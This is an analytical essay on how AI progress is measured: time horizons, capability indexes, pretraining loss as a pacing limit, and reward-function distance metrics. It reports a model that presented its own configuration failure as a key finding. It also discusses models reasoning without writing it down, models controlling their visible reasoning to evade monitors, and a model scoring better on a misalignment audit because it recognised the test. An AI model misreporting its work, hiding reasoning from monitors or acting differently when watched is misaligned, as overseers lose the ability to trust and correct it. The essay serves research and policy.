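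We would expect this difference. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the trend line on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope. With horizons doubling every four months, an error of 2.3 times changes the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about five months. The error would affect the doubling time only if it changed with task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. The longest tasks would then look too short, and progress would look slower than it was.

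### Does ten times longer mean the same thing everywhere?

Even if we measured time horizons perfectly, we would not know how much harder a longer task is for an AI. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, can help because it estimates difficulty from the results. In the simplest version, each test-taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the log-odds of a right answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results. METR's method is similar, but it uses human time as a proxy for difficulty.

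Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that substitution with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks, so an expert had supplied the value. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all systems, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Their fuller model also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, related tasks to be hard or easy together, and repeated attempts at one task to tend toward the same result. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

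The conversion curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting results on the others. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both the fuller model and a simpler version with the same flexible curve beat the shared-slope method on all 12. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For some of these systems, the new horizon falls outside METR's original confidence interval. For the strongest systems, the old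 and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities from their fuller model, rescaled to fit the same chart. The two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons were closer to these abilities than to the improved horizons. METR's straight-line method may therefore have been estimating a general ability and expressing it in minutes. If so, the minutes are less trustworthy than the shape of the trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute.

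How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to AI success in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of little correlation between the two in understanding videos, and a 2026 study in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Their own analysis covers only software tasks, and nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks longer than those in the suite.

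### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem of human time by leaving it out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics questions:

p = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a = 1 and 95% if a = 3.

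This method can compare models that have few tests in common. For example, one model may have been tested on benchmarks A and B, and a newer one only on B and C because A had become too easy. Their results on B link A and C, so all the scores can go on the same scale. METR's method can't combine ordinary benchmarks this way unless somebody times people on every question.

A disadvantage of Epoch AI's capability scale is that its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Models with similar scores are also hard to rank. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and GPT-5.2 scored 152, but their confidence intervals overlapped, running from 151.5 to 158.4 and from 149 to 157 respectively.

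Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure can show how fast AI is improving. That would require a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature.

In the simplest version of IRT, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). This equals A/(A + B), where A = e^θ and B = e^b, so the two formulas give the same predictions for every model and every question. If θ rises by one unit each year, progress is linear when measured by θ but exponential when measured by A, which grows 2.7-fold each year. No benchmark result could favor one description over the other, so we can't tell from theory alone whether progress is "really" exponential.

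A scale in minutes at least lets people compare results with something outside the test, and a change in the trend can still mean something if it appears on several different scales. Epoch AI looked for such a change by fitting trends to early data and checking how well they predicted later results. Three of its four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, clearly accelerated, apparently in connection with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, while the time horizon sped up by 40% in October. All three mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence about capability in general than it might appear.

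A single index can also be a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular job. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall ECI, at 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company choosing a programming assistant by overall ECI alone would have picked the model with the lower software score.

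### Work that a program can't grade

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions for judging whether a measure like the time horizon is valid. The first is whether the tasks are representative of real ones. They assume the tasks are representative, an assumption that METR and Epoch AI examined in November 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new measurements from METR, which had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. Horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months.

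Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research, so a forecast of when AI will automate that research needs more than a time horizon for coding.

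*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work done by Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results against the standards that human employees have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% each.

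The missing 35% was often the hard part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had made it.

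In October the two leading models were about level on both the index and the work test. A month later their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were still roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable averaged 82% on Epoch's own tasks and Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task.

This is good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ in a way that matters to an employer. It is weaker evidence about which model is better at office work in general, because the tasks and the standards come from one research group. The test is also slow because people have to grade the work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so replacing the graders with a model would probably have made the results worse.

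### What people decided

Forecasters have used the time horizon more than anyone else. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart but reports that the AI Futures Project considered it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) withdrew that forecast as much too conservative within two months, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours.

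A comparison between two models depends heavily on the details of the analysis. Going from 5 to 12 hours in two and a half months implies a doubling time of two months. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 7 hours and most other models hardly change, which implies a doubling time of nearly five months. The second figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores on them looked legitimate. But a forecaster who saw only the private results would have had much less reason to revise the forecast upward. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, and the faster growth METR measured by November suggests the upward revision was right.

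Nguyen and Fithian report that the chart also helped start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The campaign's argument depends on rapid growth over several years, which every reanalysis so far has also found. Better statistics changed the estimated horizons of old models and widened the uncertainty about new ones, but gave neither campaigners nor their opponents a reason to switch sides. Limits on AI development may need more precise measurements than a campaign does, whether the limits are based on training loss or on capability scores like those Anthropic keeps internally.

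Statistics are less helpful for deciding how urgent a slowdown is. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves to METR's results using a version of item response theory. The curves fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their predictions differ widely. Choosing between them requires a theory of what drives AI progress, which neither the time horizon nor the ECI includes.

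In Epoch's work test, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Epoch could not have justified these changes with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because no ECI score corresponds to being able to make an acceptable chart.

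## Should limits on AI development be set by training loss?

Time horizons and capability indexes depend on which tasks researchers choose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and use it to help set shared limits on development. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea but listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

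The two companies broadly agree on the aim of keeping AI systems from building ever better AI systems without human oversight, but they disagree about what to measure.

### Prediction and compression

To calculate log-perplexity, researchers run a model over text it hasn't seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that came next. The score is the average of −ln p, in nats per token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ½ scores 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to this score, which is 2 in this example.

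The loss also measures how well the model can compress text. If the sender and receiver of a file both have the model, the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and longer codes for unlikely ones. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability ½ takes 1 bit and one with probability ⅛ takes 3. A million tokens take about 162 kilobytes at a loss of 0.90 and 126 kilobytes at 0.70.

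Claude Shannon's source coding theorem sets a floor. No code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source, which is the part of the text that nobody could predict. If the text comes from a distribution P and the model predicts with a distribution Q, then

loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the entropy and KL(P‖Q) is what the model could still learn. Loss is therefore a principled metric of how well a model predicts a given kind of text. But nobody knows H(P). If it were 0.65 for OpenAI's test data, a model at 0.70 would have little left to learn, and if it were 0.30 the model would have a long way to go.

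The theorem also doesn't establish which abilities come with a given loss. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains one attempt to connect the two. Suppose a judge tries to tell human writing from a model's. Each token of human text gives the judge KL(P‖Q) nats of evidence on average. A judge who wants odds of about 150 to 1, or 5 nats, needs about 50 tokens if the divergence is 0.1 nats per token, and about 500 if it is 0.01. A model with a small enough divergence could stay convincing for a whole scientific paper.

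Liu assumed that loss would keep falling with computing power as it had before, and estimated that a model that writes human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. By 2026, developers were using models for AI research and had spent far less than that. The estimate is at best an upper limit on the cost of a model that can do useful research, because a model can do such research long before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's.

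### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He admits that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026).

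A large part of the case for using training loss is that benchmarks cover only abilities somebody thought to test and stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it gives an earlier warning than any test of the finished model.

Pachocki also expects models to become harder to monitor as loss falls. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehavior. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's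 monitors of written reasoning. He did not say exactly where the first limit should be, and colleagues soon explained online that this wasn't yet a specific proposal.

### Is loss really falling faster?

METR analyzed OpenAI's numbers within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

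How fast loss falls matters a great deal for the proposed limit. If loss keeps falling at the new rate from the unreleased model's 0.732, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and began using computing power that had been waiting for a working method. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, part of the drop was a one-time catch-up. Averaged over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.057 a year, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 in about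 seven months.

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in his reply, give this explanation some support. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's best internal model had reached 0.225, a decline of about 0.043 a year. That is about double the earlier rate, but far less than a sevenfold increase. A few points measured on different data can't prove the explanation, but they suggest that much of the jump was specific to OpenAI.

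The measurements may be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, although the post expresses doubt about this. Ord worries, among other things, that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that this probably matters little, at least for open-weight models, because their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly.

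OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. Larger vocabularies usually split a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. An uncorrected change would therefore understate the early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

### Comparing two companies

Suppose two models each compress the same text to 91 nats. One splits the text into 130 tokens, so its loss is 91/130 = 0.70 nats per token. The other splits it into 170 tokens, so its loss is 91/170 = 0.535. A limit of 0.68 nats per token would stop the second model and allow the first, although they predict the text equally well.

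Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would stop Anthropic sooner. Researchers can correct this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 91 nats on a 520-character text, both score 0.175 nats per character.

Even with that correction, the companies need to use the same text. Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2, while OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model of broadly similar capability. Tokenizers alone are unlikely to explain a threefold difference, so the companies probably used different data or units. Taken at face value, Anthropic's figures would put even Claude 1, from 2023, far beyond OpenAI's 0.68. A fair comparison needs text that no company has trained on, which rules out most public text. An outside organization could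 perhaps keep a secret collection and test every company's models on it.

### Loss misses reinforcement learning

Kaplan's strongest objection uses OpenAI's own curve. Loss measures a model after pretraining, but much of the progress since 2024 came from the reinforcement learning done afterward. The table combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

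| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three generations of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

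Loss still tracks capability over large differences, as the last row shows, but converting one to the other is unreliable. From Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI score rose by 4.7 points. From 5.1 to 5.2, loss fell by 0.011 and the score rose by 4.8. The two measures also differ on when OpenAI's progress sped up. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's public index came mainly from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's loss barely changed that year.

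Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss limit would not prevent, using 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula using each model's release date and the loss of its pretrained base explained 90% of the variation in scores on Epoch's index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point annual rise for the best open models overall.

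If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A 20-point gain would take almost three years instead of one and a half. Ivanov thinks this might be the right amount of slowing, but doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models. Companies under a cap would probably move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, which could make the remaining progress faster than the historical 52%. It could also be slower, if reinforcement learning eventually has little left to improve in a fixed base model.

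### Making a model look worse

Developers usually game a benchmark by raising their score, but under a loss limit they would want a worse one. Kaplan argues that they could get it with almost no drawback. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, neglect the format of the test data, or train a text diffusion model, which doesn't learn by ordinary next-token prediction. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss.

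*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows mathematically why this is possible. A more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match, so the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is 0.69, while a model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.50. A developer could therefore raise a good model's loss by making it overconfident, without changing its answers.

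*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example: an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each a probability of e^−50, its average loss would rise by about 0.05, enough to lift a model from 0.69 to 0.74, back over the proposed limit. An inspector who looked at the loss token by token would spot this immediately, and could correct simple overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities. Subtler changes to training would be much harder to prove.

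Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but considers loss harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan thinks capability indexes are harder to game than loss, because a company that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

### Would a limit encourage riskier training?

Kaplan also fears that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by using smaller base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the cap wouldn't apply.

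Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward the model. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training amplifies the mistake, and Anthropic has linked flawed environments to some recent incidents. Stronger pretraining, however, seems to help models generalize from alignment training. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

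Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Its low score may partly reflect that recognition, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% misalignment rate did.

OpenAI worries instead about better pretraining, because it lets models reason without writing their reasoning down. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he replies that the models companies use as monitors will improve too. Pachocki and colleagues' own study partly supports Kaplan, because it found that reinforcement learning can also increase models' control over their written reasoning. If only pretraining or only reinforcement learning is capped, the other can still make models harder to monitor.

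### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). Kaplan would combine these with a waiting period, during which a company doesn't use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

This package covers reinforcement learning, which loss alone does not, but it depends heavily on numbers that only Anthropic can produce. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that few results link its internal data to Epoch's. Scores on the two indexes are therefore not directly comparable. Anthropic's index puts Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while Epoch's puts them roughly level. Anthropic also tested its own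 models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. That may be reasonable for tracking Claude, but OpenAI would have grounds to reject a shared limit based on it.

Capability tests also become less useful over time. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, so an index could become least precise when a limit most depends on it.

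Measuring how much AI speeds up research is harder still. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need access to the company to check these figures, and even then they might not be able to publish what they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to host independent evaluators, but this would help only if the evaluators can report enough for others to judge whether a company has crossed a limit.

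### Training compute in law

California and New York had already chosen a simpler measure than training loss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 training operations as the threshold for identifying frontier models and triggering safety duties. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

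Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, notes that the wording still allows the Mythos and Fable models to have used more, so the law may cover the strongest models.

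The threshold weakens as training methods improve. If a better method achieves the same result with a third of the operations, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 needs only about 0.67 × 10^26 and falls below the threshold. A loss limit avoids this problem because a more efficient method also lowers loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Anthropic has been asking legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10^25, which would cover more models for now but weaken in the same way.

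backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters, since a small, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need. On his guess, reproducing Fable 5 with the best new methods would still take about 10^26 operations.

A different kind of compute limit may work better. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and generating training data as well as for final training runs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict all the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. A company couldn't escape this limit by splitting a training run into smaller ones or moving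 effort into reinforcement learning. It might relabel capability research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability research.

### Choosing a metric for each decision

Loss is probably the best early measure available for forecasting within one company. Kaplan opposes using loss alone as a limit, but calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss is much worse at predicting particular abilities, and forecasts of the finished model also need an estimate of what reinforcement learning will add.

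A public index run by an outside group is better for comparing companies. Its units are arbitrary, but every company's models answer the same questions, and the results reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Loss could become useful for this purpose if companies agreed to measure it on the same secret text and divide it by the number of characters. Anthropic's internal index could be useful only if outsiders could inspect and rerun its benchmarks.

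A binding limit is the hardest case because it gives companies a reason to manipulate whatever it measures. Loss alone would have ranked o3 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order, and thresholds on training compute per run already miss some frontier models. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary cap on loss would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development. That seems right, since a limit on total computing power for capability research would be harder to evade, and a fixed waiting period needs hardly any measurement. Anthropic has already postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

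Loss and capability scores would work better as triggers for inspection than as limits, and either one alone would be enough to trigger it. This rule would have led to inspections of both GPT-4.5 and o3. It would also flag some harmless models, but an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than an unnecessary ban, and companies would have less reason to distort the numbers.

Developers also need a metric for deciding when to end a pause, whichever metric they use to start it. Pachocki's milestone for resuming is better monitoring. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Companies have no measure of their ability to detect misalignment that is as precise as their measure of training loss.

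## Can alignment itself be measured from a definition?

Training loss has an exact definition, so researchers can measure it precisely. Some have tried to define parts of alignment just as exactly, including deception, having a goal, and how far a reward function is from what people want. Others test the same properties with benchmarks that need no such definition.

### Distances between reward functions

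A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step in which a system takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. A discount γ, such as 0.99, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Developers often fit the reward function to people's judgments, so they want to know how far it is from the reward people have in mind.

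Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they differ. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change the best policy. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy.

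The main such difference is potential shaping. Suppose a robot earns a bonus for moving toward a door and loses it for moving away. If Φ rates each position, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, these terms cancel except for one that depends only on where the robot started, so it is the same for every policy.

EPIC has three steps:

1. Cancel the shaping by replacing R with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S, S′ and A are random states and a random action. The added terms are typical rewards for leaving s′ and s, so they offset any bonus attached to a position.
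2. Put both functions on the same scale, which the correlation ρ between them does automatically.
3. Calculate the distance √((1 − ρ)/2) over a sample of steps. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In one example, two reward functions for a small grid had the same best route, so an engineer comparing policies trained on them would have seen no difference. But the EPIC distance between the functions was 0.27, because one heavily penalized falling off a "cliff" beside the route. On a slippery floor, the best route under that function stayed further from the edge. Someone deciding whether to move a robot to a slippery floor would need to know about this difference.

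Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward. Regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards. K is large if some steps are much more common under the trained policies than in the sample. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of −1 or 1, no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is 1,600 × K × D. If K is 10, the bound exceeds 200 when D is above 0.0125, so it gives no information about regret.

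The distance was more informative than the bound. In a maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between several reward functions and the true one, then trained policies on each. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward function | EPIC distance, random exploration | EPIC distance, mixed exploration | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
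| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between attempts | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations (positions only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations (positions and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the metric | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, small distances went with good results, even after the researchers moved a wall. But Mirage, which gives a larger reward at one wrong place than at the goal, had the smallest distance when the sample came from random exploration. Random movement rarely reached that place, while a policy trained on Mirage was rewarded for going there. A sample that mixed expert and random movement exposed the problem.

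### STARC's guarantee

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that EPIC bounds the loss relative to the size of the rewards. Rewards can be large at every step yet differ little between good and bad policies, so a loss that is small relative to the rewards could equal the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. They prove that EPIC gives no bound relative to that gap.

Their own family of metrics follows the same outline:

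1. Remove potential shaping, and also differences in how a reward is spread over chance outcomes. If a lever leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, paying 10 in one room and 0 in the other is equivalent to paying 5 in both.
2. Divide each function by its overall size.
3. Take a distance between the results, such as the square root of the summed squared differences.

The distance d is zero exactly when two reward functions rank every policy the same way. For the guarantee, suppose a developer switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. If J₁ is a policy's total true reward, then

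J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant for the environment. If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, the switch could lose at most 10% of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound: some switch that R₂ approves must lose at least a fixed multiple of d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other metric with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

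That sounds close to what John Wentworth wants from a True Name, since it covers every policy that optimization might find. But constant factors matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, and a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how they measured size and distance raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The theorem doesn't imply that this change would help, and they found it by trying many combinations.

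Distances were harder to estimate for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. A reward function that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, which is enough to choose between them but not to use the guarantee.

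### The missing reference

Both metrics compare a learned reward with the true reward, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely have the true reward outside benchmarks. If they had it, they could usually train on it directly.

The metrics are therefore mostly useful to people who study reward learning on tasks with known answers. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a description. Its tasks reward only reaching a goal, which makes the shaping step trivial, so the ordinary correlation between CLIP's scores and the true rewards is enough to calculate the EPIC distance.

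Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. A benchmark's makers could build a good stand-in for the true reward from a large set of human judgments. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. But finding ε also requires knowing the true reward. Researchers could instead train several reward models by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. This would not reveal a mistake that all the methods share, such as human raters' preference for confident answers.

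### Does accuracy pick the right reward model?

Developers of language models usually compare reward models by accuracy instead. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the better answer higher. Computing this score requires only rankings from people, not a true reward function.

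Accuracy is already unaffected by some of the differences that EPIC has to remove, because doubling all scores, or adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt, doesn't change which answer ranks first. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result from training, because training pushes the model toward answers unlike those in the test, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Mirage shows that EPIC has a similar weakness when its sample is too narrow.

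Studies of how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the model trained with it have had mixed results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive relationship, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al., 2024) trained language models with different reward models and had people vote on the results. Accuracy on a large set of real human preferences was among the better predictors. How well accuracy predicts quality therefore seems to depend heavily on which pairs the benchmark contains.

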